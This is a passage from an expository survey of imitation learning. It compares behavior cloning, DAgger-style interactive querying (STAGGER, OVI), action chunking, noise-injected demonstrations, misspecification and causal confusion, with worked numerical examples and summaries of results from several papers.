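In the version they analyze, every policy in Π starts with the same weight. At each decision, the learner draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and takes that policy's action. After each answer, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the expert's action. The engineer keeps the learner's policies from all N rounds and picks one at random for each deployment episode.

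The proof resembles the halving argument for one answer per episode, but it adds up log loss instead of counting mistakes. The initial weights sum to 1. If the learner gave the expert's action a probability of 0.8, the sum of the weights shrinks to 0.8 of its previous value. It can never fall below 1/|Π|, because the expert's own policy keeps its initial weight. The total log loss over all rounds is therefore at most log|Π|, or 13.8 for a million candidates. The probability of a wrong action is never larger than the log loss, so the error rates of the N policies, each on its own states, also add up to at most 13.8 on average. By the performance difference lemma, the final policy's average gap is at most

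μH·log|Π|/N.

For a guarantee that fails with probability at most p, Li and Zhang replace log|Π| by log|Π| + 2·log(1/p).

Updating after every answer is important for this result. If the expert labels a whole episode at once, the learner can't use the first answer until the expert has given the rest. According to Li and Zhang, this delay can raise the number of answers required by a factor of H. They also analyze a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole episodes, and its guarantee only matches that of log-loss cloning.

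To compare the methods on the same budget, suppose the engineer can spend B units. That pays for B/H recordings or B/C answers. Leaving out constants and the failure probability, the bounds are RH·log|Π|/B for cloning and CμH·log|Π|/B for STAGGER. STAGGER has the better guarantee if

C ≪ R/μ,

meaning that an answer costs far less, relative to a recorded pair, than the whole return range does relative to a single recoverable error.

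With H = R = 1,000, μ = 5, C = 3 and a million candidates, a budget of 300,000 units covers 300 recordings, and the bound for cloning is 1,000 × 13.8/300 = 46 points. The same budget covers 100,000 answers, and the bound for STAGGER is 5 × 1,000 × 13.8/100,000 = 0.69 points. STAGGER's guarantee is about 67 times better, and it would still be better at any C below 200. However, if one error could lose all 1,000 points, R/μ would be 1 and STAGGER would have no advantage even at C = 1.

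This calculation compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show that the finished policies would differ by a factor of 67. The cloning bound assumes that the learner loses everything in any episode where it departs from the expert. With μ = 5, the learner may often recover and lose much less. Li and Zhang leave open how many answers an interactive method needs in general.

The budget also leaves out driving time, which Li and Zhang assume is free. STAGGER asks the expert about only one state per episode, so 100,000 answers take 100,000 episodes. At ten decisions per second, that is almost 2,800 hours of driving by a learner that starts out incompetent, compared with a little over 8 hours for the 300 recordings. This may not matter in a fast simulator, but on a road the extra driving time would outweigh any saving in the expert's time. The engineer could reduce the driving by asking several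 questions per episode, though answers from the same episode may be largely redundant.

Part of the saving comes from avoiding such redundancy. On the two roads, the state never changes during an episode, so a single answer is as informative as a full recording. STAGGER gets this information at a cost of C units, compared with H units for a recording. But an engineer who stopped each recording after its first decision would get it for only 1 unit, without asking any questions. In this example, requesting single answers instead of full recordings lowers the cost even though the learner visits exactly the same states as the expert.

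### Results in simulation

Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Each episode had 1,000 decisions, and the experts were trained neural networks. When an answer cost the same as a recorded pair, STAGGER often came close to the expert's performance with far fewer answers than the number of pairs cloning needed. The difference was small for Ant and Hopper and larger on the harder tasks. At C = 2, where STAGGER had half as many answers as cloning had recorded pairs, it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks. On Walker2D, the results suggest a benefit even at C = 3.

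A two- to threefold advantage is much smaller than the one in the worked example, although the two figures aren't directly comparable without a value of μ for each robot. The theory also covers only discrete actions, so the experiments fall partly outside it.

Some of the difference may come from how cloning received its data. Its pairs came in order from consecutive expert episodes, so neighboring pairs were nearly identical, while each of STAGGER's answers came from a new episode. Comparing STAGGER with cloning on pairs picked at random from many expert episodes would separate the benefit of variety from that of visiting the learner's own states.

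### Starting from recordings

An engineer rarely has to choose between the two kinds of data. Many projects already have recordings, and an early policy trained on them makes fewer of the mistakes that waste the expert's answers. WARM-STAGGER, Li and Zhang's combined method, first removes every policy that disagrees with any of the recordings, then runs STAGGER on those that remain. Leaving out constants and the failure probability, its gap is at most the smaller of

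R·log|Π̃|/n and μH·log|Π_rec|/N,

where n is the number of recordings, N the number of answers, and Π_rec the set of policies that match the recordings. The second expression is never larger than STAGGER's own bound, because the recordings can only shrink the class.

The first expression can be worse than the bound for cloning. Π̃ contains every policy that can be formed by choosing a candidate from Π separately for each decision. The proof needs this larger class because the learner draws a new candidate at each decision. In the worst case, log|Π̃| is H times log|Π|, which cancels the benefit of sharing parameters. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove the extra factor of H.

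They also give an example in which the combination does far better than either method alone. The car drives along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong action sends it over. The right action usually leads to another position on the edge and occasionally to a safe slope. On the slope, the right action leads back to the edge, while a wrong one leads to a rest area that the car can leave only by one particular action.

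Cloning soon learns to drive along the edge, which the recordings show constantly. But each of the many positions on the slope comes up rarely, and no recording shows the rest area, so the cloned car eventually makes a mistake on the slope and gets stuck. STAGGER's first policies go over the cliff almost immediately, so a question asked at a random moment is nearly always about the bottom of the cliff, where no answer helps.

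WARM-STAGGER learns how to act on the edge from recordings. When it makes a mistake on the slope, it spends most of the episode in the rest area, so a random question is likely to reveal the way out. Li and Zhang prove that once the recordings cover the whole edge, three or fewer answers are enough to match the expert's return with probability at least one half. The theorem assumes at least 160 times as many positions on the slope as on the edge, and at least ten times as many actions as there are decisions in an episode, so the size of the saving is specific to this example.

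In a simulation with 200 edge positions, 1,000 slope positions and 100 decisions per episode, the learner still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely when it started with 200 recorded pairs. With 800 pairs, it needed far fewer expert actions in total than either cloning or STAGGER. With 3,200, it improved as soon as it began querying the expert.

The advantage was smaller on the four MuJoCo robots. Li and Zhang gave each method a budget equal to the cost of 400 recorded pairs for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two. Recordings made up an eighth, a quarter or half of WARM-STAGGER's expert data. When answers cost no more than recorded pairs, it did about as well as STAGGER and slightly better on Ant. When they cost twice as much, it did better than both alternatives, provided it had a suitable share of recordings, which an engineer would have to choose before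 seeing the results. The budgets were also very small, since 400 pairs cover less than half of one full episode. The tests therefore don't show whether the advantage would remain after hundreds of recordings, when cloning may already be close to the expert.

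## Continuous control and recovery data collected without further queries

The guarantees for behavior cloning and DAgger rely on counting mistakes, which works for discrete actions like button presses and tokens but not for continuous ones like steering angles and joint torques. If the expert steers 3.2 degrees and the learner steers 3.2001, that counts as a mistake, so even a well-trained learner can make one at every decision.

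Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show this with a small example. The expert's action depends on one number between 0 and 1, through an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action, but in the worst case it almost never matches the action exactly. After a million examples, its action is typically off by about a millionth, but the error rate ε is still 100 percent, so the bound εH² gives no useful guarantee. The log-loss guarantee also fails, because it relies on the learner reproducing the expert's exact actions.

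Rounding every angle to the nearest tenth of a degree makes exact matches possible again, but the car then drives with rounded angles, and more recordings don't remove the rounding error. How well the car drives still depends on whether small errors grow.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Let x(t) be the car's distance from the expert's path after t decisions, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + error.

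The number a depends both on how the car moves by itself and on how the learner steers. If the car starts on the path and each decision adds an error of 0.1 millimeters, the distances are:

| Decisions | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 mm | 1 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 50 | 0.99 mm | 5 mm | 11.6 cm |
| 100 | 1.00 mm | 10 mm | 13.8 m |

When a = 0.9, old errors shrink fast enough that the distance never exceeds 1 millimeter, but when a = 1.1 they grow, and the car is off the road after ten seconds. Making each error a hundred times smaller delays this by only 48 decisions, or about five seconds. The car can lose at most 600 points, so exponential growth describes how quickly a tiny error leads to losing them all.

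Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict definition of a *stable* system. Take two copies of the system that start in states x₁ and x₁′ and receive the actions u₁, u₂, … and u₁′, u₂′, …. For some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1, the distance between them must satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + the sum over k = 1, …, t of Cρ^{t−k}‖u_k − u_k′‖.

The effect of every past difference therefore fades geometrically. The one-line example with a = 0.9 meets the condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. A system is stable in *open loop* if the condition holds for actions fixed in advance, and in *closed loop* if it holds while a policy reacts to the state. A system can be stable in open loop and in closed loop with the expert, but unstable in closed loop with the learner.

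### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof in Simchowitz and colleagues starts from two systems that the learner can't tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two components, u and v. For one choice of their parameters, the systems are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + u | −0.9375x + 0.375y + u |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + v | 0.5y + v |
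| Expert's u | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Expert's v | 0.375x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control. In both, the expert brings x to zero in one step and halves y. If every recording starts with x = 0, then x stays at zero, both experts choose u = −0.375y and v = 0, and the recordings are identical.

Suppose a small error makes x nonzero. Near the expert's path, a smooth policy is almost linear, so the learner's action is about u = kx − 0.375y for some number k. Each decision multiplies x by 1.25 + k in System 1 and by k − 0.9375 in System 2. For x to shrink, k must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in System 1, but between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in System 2. No k meets both conditions. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.156, multiplies the size of x by about 1.094 per decision in either system, or by about 7,800 over 100 decisions.

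Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert, who acts whenever y isn't zero. System 1 settles on its own because x and y counteract each other. Copying the expert is part of the problem there because the recorded action, u = −0.375y, cancels some of that effect.

In the full construction, half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's first action exactly cancels a complicated function of the state. The learner can only estimate this function from n recordings, which leaves it with a small nonzero x, of size ε_n. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for a family of such problems, some learner achieves a training error of order ε_n. Yet any learner restricted to *simple* policies has, on at least one problem in the family, an execution error of at least about

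1.05^H · ε_n,

up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and curved its policy can be. At H = 100, the factor is 131, and at H = 200 it is about 17,000. If ε_n falls as 1/n, every 14 extra decisions double the number of recordings needed to keep this bound constant.

A policy is simple in this sense if it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. An ordinary smooth network trained with squared error qualifies. The training method makes no difference, and knowing the cost function doesn't help, if the learner can't try out the system or question the expert. In the two-system example, one expert answer at a state with x ≠ 0 would be enough to tell the systems apart, because the two experts push x in opposite directions.

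### When the system itself is unstable

A second theorem drops the requirement of open-loop stability, though the expert still keeps the system stable. The lower bound becomes about 2^H · ε_n, up to a constant ceiling, and applies to every non-interactive method, including those that use discontinuous, randomized or history-dependent policies. The number of state dimensions required for the proof grows only logarithmically with episode length, and 57 are enough for H = 600.

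In one dimension, more complicated policies can avoid this failure. Suppose the next x is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth deterministic policy fails near zero for at least one of the two signs. A policy that alternates between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x reaches zero within two decisions, and x never exceeds 2.2 times its initial size. A policy with memory can infer the sign from its first step. Choosing the sign at random at each decision also works with high probability, although a rare long run of wrong guesses makes x very large.

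Rounding can help under stronger conditions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that with log loss, the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with H if the system is stable and the probability that the policy chooses noticeably different actions in two states shrinks as the states get closer. Ordinary smoothness of the policy isn't enough. Fixed bins suit this condition better than a learned set of representative actions, which can fit the recordings closely and still violate it.

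### Diffusion policies and action chunking

Two popular methods in robotics produce policies that aren't simple. A *diffusion policy* refines random numbers into an action over several steps, so its randomness can differ from state to state. *Action chunking* predicts several actions at once and executes them without checking the state in between.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a four-dimensional version of their stable system, with 8,192 recordings, 80 starting states and episodes of up to 32 decisions. They measured the largest drift along a direction in which the expert stays at zero. An ordinary cloned network drifted badly, and the drift increased during training even as the error on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies drifted less, and executing chunks of actions reduced the drift further.

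Purely random actions eventually drifted less than any learned policy, because the system settles by itself. The measure ignores how well the actions match the expert's, so less drift doesn't make random actions good imitations. The researchers also built the system to be difficult, so the test doesn't show how often robots face this problem.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit of chunking to the system's stability. Suppose the system alone shrinks a deviation by 10 percent per decision, but the learner's flawed reaction triples it each time it looks at the state. If the learner looks at every decision, the deviation grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per decision. If it looks only once every 11 decisions, the factor for the whole chunk is 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94, so the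 deviation shrinks. If the system alone enlarged deviations by 10 percent per decision, longer chunks would only let the deviation grow more.

They prove that with long enough chunks in an open-loop stable system, the execution error is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the other constants. The theorem also assumes that the learner's policy would be stable under the dynamics its own predictions imply. Chunking gives the learner fewer chances to react badly, but it supplies no information about how the expert recovers.

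Robot arms are often nearly open-loop stable because the policy commands a position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. With 100 demonstrations of a simulated task, hanging a tool on a stand, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer action chunks raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

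Action chunking may also help for reasons other than stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy trained to act on an older observation can often match a chunked one. An older observation doesn't include the learner's latest errors, so acting on it also limits how strongly the policy reacts to them.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The experiment added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Over 24 decisions, the deviation shrank by at least half in at most 5.5 percent of states on any task. It at least doubled in 3 to 31 percent, depending on the task and on where the states came from. Over the first eight decisions, it doubled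 in 40 to 85 percent. Most of the growth came early and then leveled off, so the deviation neither shrank steadily, as the theorem assumes, nor kept growing exponentially.

Letting the policy replan at every decision often stopped the growth but almost never clearly reversed it. Goyal concludes that robots need explicit training on disturbed states to correct their own errors. The experiment didn't measure which chunk length gives the most successful policy.

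### Noise during the demonstrations

One way to collect recovery data is to disturb the expert. While a person drives, a computer adds small random amounts to the steering. The car wanders off the center line, the driver steers back, and the recorder stores the driver's intended action in each state. The learner gets examples of recovery without anyone having to label its own driving.

DART, the 2017 method whose humanoid tests came up earlier, shapes this noise to resemble the learner's errors. As *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes it, DART trains a policy on the data so far and averages (π(s) − π_E(s))(π(s) − π_E(s))ᵀ over the states the disturbed expert visited. This gives a matrix Σ̂ that shows which parts of the action the learner gets wrong and how those errors vary together. The covariance of the noise for the next demonstrations is

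Σ = α/(H · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂,

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the diagonal entries and α is a guess at the finished policy's total squared error over an episode. If the learner gets the steering wrong more than the speed, most of the noise goes into the steering. The robot never has to run a bad policy, but the expert has to work against the noise, and a poor guess for α can mean repeating the demonstrations.

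Zhang and colleagues show that much simpler noise, equally strong in every direction and not adjusted to the learner, can be enough. In the two-system example, if noise pushes x to 0.1 when y = 0, the expert would answer about −0.125 in System 1 and +0.094 in System 2. If the learner fits these answers to within 0.001, its estimate of k is off by about 0.01. If the noise pushed x to 0.001 instead, the same fitting error could put k off by 1, enough to make a stable system unstable.

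This also explains the form of their guarantee. The squared execution error is at most about

(H/σ²) · (squared training error),

where σ is the noise level, so the growth in H is linear instead of exponential. The guarantee covers systems that are unstable in open loop. It doesn't contradict the second lower bound, which concerns recordings of the undisturbed expert. Errors in the learner's actions and noise in the expert's actions enter the system in the same way, so the noise produces the most data in the directions where errors grow fastest.

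The expert must be able to stabilize the system, and both the system and the policies must be smooth, which limits how large σ can be. About half the recordings should be noise-free, because noise slightly changes the expert's average path. A learner trained only on noisy runs can therefore keep an error that depends on σ, even if it fits those runs perfectly.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues collected all the data in one go, using trained networks as experts. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policies did about as well as those from DAgger and DART. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either, because DAgger collected data with poor early policies and DART's noise could be too aggressive. Storing the noisy action instead of the expert's intended one ruined the policy at high noise levels.

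Perturbing states after they are recorded still requires someone or something to supply the right action. If the engineer keeps the old action, the learner learns to ignore deviations instead of correcting them. In *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022) instead queried an expert network for a new action in each perturbed state. Their method needed far fewer expert episodes than ordinary behavioral cloning, but it relies on an expert that can be queried without limit.

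Some demonstrations may vary enough without added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are *well spread*. Roughly, the states' probability density must change gradually, with little probability near the edge of the region they cover. The expert must also stabilize the system, and both the expert's and the learner's policies must be smooth. The error then grows at most linearly with H, plus a term for the states near the edge. No experiment accompanies the theorem, and it requires variation in every direction of the state space, which a skilled driver rarely provides.

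### Adding noise to recorded interventions

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* avoids disturbing the expert by starting from interventions already recorded. It generates extra recovery data in three steps:

1. Compare the actions a diffusion policy predicts along a recorded intervention with what the expert did next. The differences give the shape of the noise, as in DART.
2. Run simulations with actions blended from the policy's and the expert's, using several blend ratios. The distance at which the robot settles from the expert's path, extrapolated to the policy acting alone, gives the size of the noise.
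3. Move recorded states by random amounts of this shape and size, and compute a smooth path from each one back to the expert's trajectory.

The recovery actions come from a formula, much like those ALVINN's software computed for its shifted images. This works here because the robot takes joint positions as commands, so a simple controller can connect two nearby states. The method also needs a simulator for the blended runs.

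In a simulated task, a flat three-jointed arm had to reach a target between obstacles, with a planning program as the expert. Cloning succeeded in 68.0 percent of trials. Interventions alone raised this to 79.9 percent after one round and 87.3 percent after five. Adding calibrated noise raised those figures to 82.0 and 89.3 percent, with an average advantage of 2.8 percentage points over the five rounds. The best fixed noise level did equally well, so the benefit of calibration is that the engineer doesn't have to search for that level. The search could be tedious because the best level fell from 8–16 typical movement steps in the first round to 2–4 by the fourth.

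In a more realistic arm simulation with camera images, cloning succeeded 58.0 percent of the time, and two rounds of interventions barely changed that rate. With calibrated noise, the success rate was 68.8 percent after the first round and 63.4 percent after the second. These averages come from three repetitions with standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the second-round advantage is uncertain.

### When noise can replace corrections

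Adding noise to the expert's actions can replace corrections when the learner's errors are small deviations that the disturbed expert would also experience. If steering noise keeps a car within 20 centimeters of the center, the demonstrations show the learner how to return from there, but not what to do on the roadside or after taking the wrong exit, because an expert with slightly disturbed steering never ends up in those situations.

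Contact between objects creates similar gaps. A slightly different grip can make a cup fall, which breaks the smoothness assumption, and random nudges may rarely recreate the particular way the learner keeps half-dropping it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for robots doing delicate work. They leave open how much querying the expert repeatedly would improve on noisy demonstrations alone.

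When robot time is plentiful but expert time is scarce, the robot can look for recoveries itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, send the robot to unfamiliar states from which its current policy can probably return. This method can't find a recovery that only the expert knows.

In the flat-arm experiment, the first round of interventions raised cloning's success rate by 11.9 percentage points, and the noise raised it by another 2.1. The noise made the corrections more effective in this experiment, but they were still needed.

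## Experts the learner cannot copy exactly

Many of the guarantees so far assume realizability, and all of them assume the expert's actions are worth copying. When either assumption fails, a gap can remain however many recordings the engineer collects. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this *misspecification error* from errors caused by too few demonstrations or imperfect training. Misspecification error depends only on the expert and the policy class, so a better algorithm or more computation can't remove it. Corrections help with only some of these problems.

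### Choosing from an imperfect class

If no policy in the class matches the expert everywhere but one comes close, training should select that one. Minimizing log loss works well when the class contains the expert, but here it can select a much worse policy.

For example, candidate A copies the expert perfectly in 99 percent of episodes. In the other 1 percent, a motorcycle comes up behind the car, and A gives each of the expert's actions a probability of one in a million. Candidate B gets the first decision right only 1 percent of the time but copies the expert perfectly after that. On the expert's recordings, B's log loss is log(100) = 4.6 per episode, whatever the episode's length. A's log loss is 13.8 per decision in the motorcycle episodes, so its average over all episodes is 0.138H, where H is the number of decisions per episode. With 10 decisions, A's loss is 1.4, and training picks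 A. With 100 decisions, A's loss is 13.8, so training picks B, which departs from the expert in 99 percent of episodes. More recordings make this choice more certain.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure such failures with the squared *Hellinger distance*. It adds up (√p − √q)² over all possible episodes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an episode. A's distance from the expert is 0.02, and B's is 1.8. They look for guarantees of the form

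distance of the trained policy ≤ C · (distance of the best candidate) + a term that vanishes with more recordings.

For log loss, they prove that C can grow in proportion to H, even if no candidate gives any action an extreme probability.

A method called the ρ-estimator avoids this and keeps C constant using only the recordings. It compares candidates in pairs, and each recorded episode contributes a number between −1 and 1, so a rare episode can't dominate. An ordinary episode favors A over B by 0.82 and a motorcycle episode favors B by almost 1, so the average favors A by 0.80 at any horizon. But the method requires finding the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks.

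Querying the expert interactively doesn't remove the obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that fits the decisions one after another can keep C below the order of H in general. This includes forward training, which queries the expert but must fit the early decisions before collecting the expert's later ones. In the proof's example, the best candidate's distance is only 2^−H, so the theorem limits how small C can be but doesn't show that practical losses are large. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make C grow much more slowly than a power of H for simple language models that compute token probabilities from fixed features. With only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce C by any chosen constant factor.

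Being able to question the expert may not make a good policy easier to find when the learner's class of policies doesn't contain the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Jia and colleagues showing that, in some such problems, finding a nearly optimal policy takes about as many questions to the expert, or trials in a simulator, as there are candidate policies. This holds even if each answer gives the exact expected return of an action with the expert in control afterwards. With a million candidates, a learner could need on the order of a million questions, whereas the halving learner needed at most 19 corrections when the class contained the expert.

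Efficient learning therefore requires more structure. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that in states the expert visits, the learner's class can improve on any of its own policies almost as much as an unrestricted choice of actions could. If the improvement falls short by at most ε_Π, their algorithm loses at most about Hε_Π points to misspecification. The algorithm learns a reward function from the recordings and practices using that reward, without asking the expert anything. The researchers also advise starting practice from states that a good policy in the learner's class can reach. For example, a humanoid robot that can't jump like a person gains little from practicing a basketball dunk starting next to the rim.

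### When the closest policy is not the best

The Hellinger distance measures how closely a learner copies the expert, but the engineer cares about return. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proves that recordings can contain too little information about return, even if an episode has only one decision.

Suppose the expert solves 99 percent of math problems with algebra that a small learner can't reproduce, and 1 percent by trial and error, which it can. Both methods always give the right answer. A set of 100 recordings contains one usable example on average, and none 37 percent of the time. In general, the number of recordings needed grows with the largest ratio between the probability that the best candidate the learner can reproduce gives a solution and the probability that the expert gives it, which is 100 here. An interactive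 learner can instead solve a problem by trial and error and ask how likely the expert would be to produce that solution. The probability is only 1 percent, but it is still far higher than for a wrong solution.

Matching the expert's probabilities doesn't always produce a good policy, however. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an action is a pair of numbers (x, y), and it earns a point if y is at least 0. Every policy draws its actions from a bell curve of fixed width around some center, and the expert's center is (−2, 2). Training the learner on its own outputs to match the expert's probabilities, as in on-policy distillation, moves its center as close to the expert's as its restrictions allow. If the learner must keep the center of x at 0, it ends up at (0, 2) and still earns the point 97.7 percent of the time, because x doesn't affect the reward. If it must use the same center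 for x and y, it compromises between copying x and copying y. It ends up at (0, 0) and earns the point only half the time, although the permitted center (2, 2) would have earned it 97.7 percent of the time.

### Learning values instead of actions

A learner that can't represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent how good each action is. Suppose a road has 1,000 places where either lane is equally good, and the expert habitually picks one lane in each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of habits, and realizability requires the learner's policy class to include the expert's. The value function is the same for all of them because both lanes have equal value at each place.

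*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* turns this into an algorithm called OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation). It assumes only that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's Q^E from the performance difference lemma. Like forward training, OVI learns one decision at a time. For decision h, it does the following:

1. Run the policies already learned for the first h − 1 decisions, record the states they reach at decision h, and ask the expert for its action in each.
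2. Start with a policy π that chooses among all actions at random.
3. Find the Q in 𝒬 that makes the expert look best compared with π, by maximizing the sum of Q(s, expert's action) − (average of Q(s, a) when π picks a) over the recorded states.
4. Multiply each probability π(a|s) by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then use the average of all the policies for decision h.

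For example, if two actions have values 1 and 0 and η = 0.5, one update raises the better action's probability from 50 to 62 percent.

This works because, by the same lemma, the optimality gap is the total difference in Q^E between the expert's actions and the learner's in the states the learner visits. OVI doesn't have access to Q^E, but if the difference is almost zero even under the candidate for Q^E least favorable to the learner, it can be no larger under Q^E itself.

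The number of questions grows with log|𝒬| and does not depend on how large a policy class would have to be to contain the expert. The dependence on the horizon H is worse than for behavior cloning or DAgger. When the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the bound on the number of questions needed for a gap of ε grows as H⁵/ε⁴. An improved version reduces this to H³/ε² but needs as many learner episodes as the original.

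Passive methods can't always close the optimality gap. Suppose two roads at a junction are equally good and the expert always goes left. The right-hand road leads to a second junction, where one turn earns a point and the other earns nothing. The learner has two candidate value functions, which differ only in which turn earns the point. A learner that acts on values has no reason to prefer the left-hand road, so it takes the right-hand road half the time and then picks the wrong turn on half of those trips. It loses a quarter of a point on average, even with unlimited recordings of the expert, but could learn the correct turn by asking the expert once at the second junction.

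A passive learner could avoid the second junction by copying the left turn. But if there are X starting junctions, each with its own habitual turn, the learner has to see the expert's choice at nearly all of them. The paper proves that any passive method may need on the order of X/ε recordings here, even with two decisions per episode and two candidate value functions. Knowing only the reward function isn't enough, even for an interactive learner, because the reward doesn't show which action leads to a rewarding state.

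The experiments tested OVI on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, while the learners' layers had between 2 and 64 units. Passive methods received 10 expert episodes, and interactive methods had 10 rounds of expert answers on their own episodes. Behavior cloning and DAgger did well at the full width of 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did better than both at every width and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, a passive value-based method, generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

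These tests used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all decisions, and they don't show whether OVI works for large models. On a separate artificial task, OVI closed its optimality gap much faster than DAgger, but only DAgger's episodes became more similar to the expert's. OVI didn't have to copy the expert's arbitrary habits.

### Misleading cues

A learner can also fail because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is only an effect of braking.

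If the light shows the previous action, this is the same shortcut as in Spencer and colleagues' braking example. For a driver who brakes once a minute for 20 decisions, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on only 2 of each minute's 600 decisions, the first decision of braking and the first one after it. But when this policy drives alone, the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

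The problem can be hard to see in recorded data. In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, a network that also saw the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the networks drove in a game, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though with a wide spread. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in simulated control tasks and Atari games. Cloned policies with this extra input had almost no error on held-out expert data, but they earned less reward than policies without it or needed many more demonstrations to match them.

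Asking the expert what to do in states the learner reaches exposes the false cue. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the learner keeps driving with the light off, and the expert answers "brake" at every decision. In the recordings, the expert braked with the light off only at the moment braking started. After a few such episodes, only the pedestrian's presence, not the light, still predicts the expert's answers.

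DAgger would collect these answers along with many uninformative ones. De Haan and colleagues choose their questions to test which inputs matter. They train one network with randomly hidden inputs, which gives them a separate policy for every subset of inputs. They let a mixture of these policies act, pick the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert about those. They then keep the inputs that best explain the answers. In the car, a policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the pedestrian disagree as soon as a pedestrian appears while the light is off, so the expert's answer in that state favors one of them.

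On two simple tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and controlling a one-legged hopping robot, this method identified the true causes of the expert's actions by asking the expert a small number of questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on the first task and tens of thousands on the second to earn similar rewards. On the Atari games, asking the expert questions didn't help, and De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. When they instead scored each subset of inputs by the reward its policy earned in trial episodes, performance improved in all three games. The method also needs inputs that keep the cue separate from the real causes, so a network first had to compress the images into 30 or 50 numbers.

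### Missing information

If the expert sees something the learner can't, asking the expert for the correct action doesn't help in the same way. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention hand gestures at intersections, which a human driver understands but a self-driving car may not. Suppose a police officer waves cars left or right equally often, and the learner's camera can't make out the gesture. If the engineer asks for the correct action in 1,000 such states, about 500 answers will be "left" and 500 "right". More answers only give a more precise estimate of that proportion. No policy using only the camera image can choose the correct turn more than half the time.

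Imitation can even do worse than guessing which way to turn. If the steering angle is continuous, training with squared error averages the left and right turns, so the car drives straight, which the expert never does. Training with log loss would avoid this averaging, but the learner would still have to guess.

A cautious driver who couldn't see the gesture might stop and wait. The expert never demonstrates this because it always knows where to go. AggreVaTe's costs are misleading here, as they were on the narrow road between two cliffs, because they are calculated as if the expert takes over. Suppose a wrong turn loses 100 points and waiting for one decision loses 1. Guessing then loses 50 points on average, so waiting looks much better. But the learner faces the same choice at the next decision, so it waits again and never leaves the junction. OVI doesn't solve this either, because the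 expert's values depend on the gesture and the learner can't represent them.

The engineer has to change what the learner knows or whom it imitates. A better camera could help, as could memory if an earlier image showed the gesture clearly. Alternatively, the expert could answer using only the learner's view. It might then choose to wait, which the learner could copy.

### Experts who make random mistakes

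Demonstrations can also be hard to copy because the expert makes mistakes. If an expert has an independent 10 percent chance of a mistake at each decision, about one in 194 demonstrations of 50 decisions is free of mistakes. For demonstrations of 100 decisions, it is about one in 37,600.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how well a learner can match the *clean expert*, the policy the expert would follow without its mistakes. At each decision, the noisy expert follows

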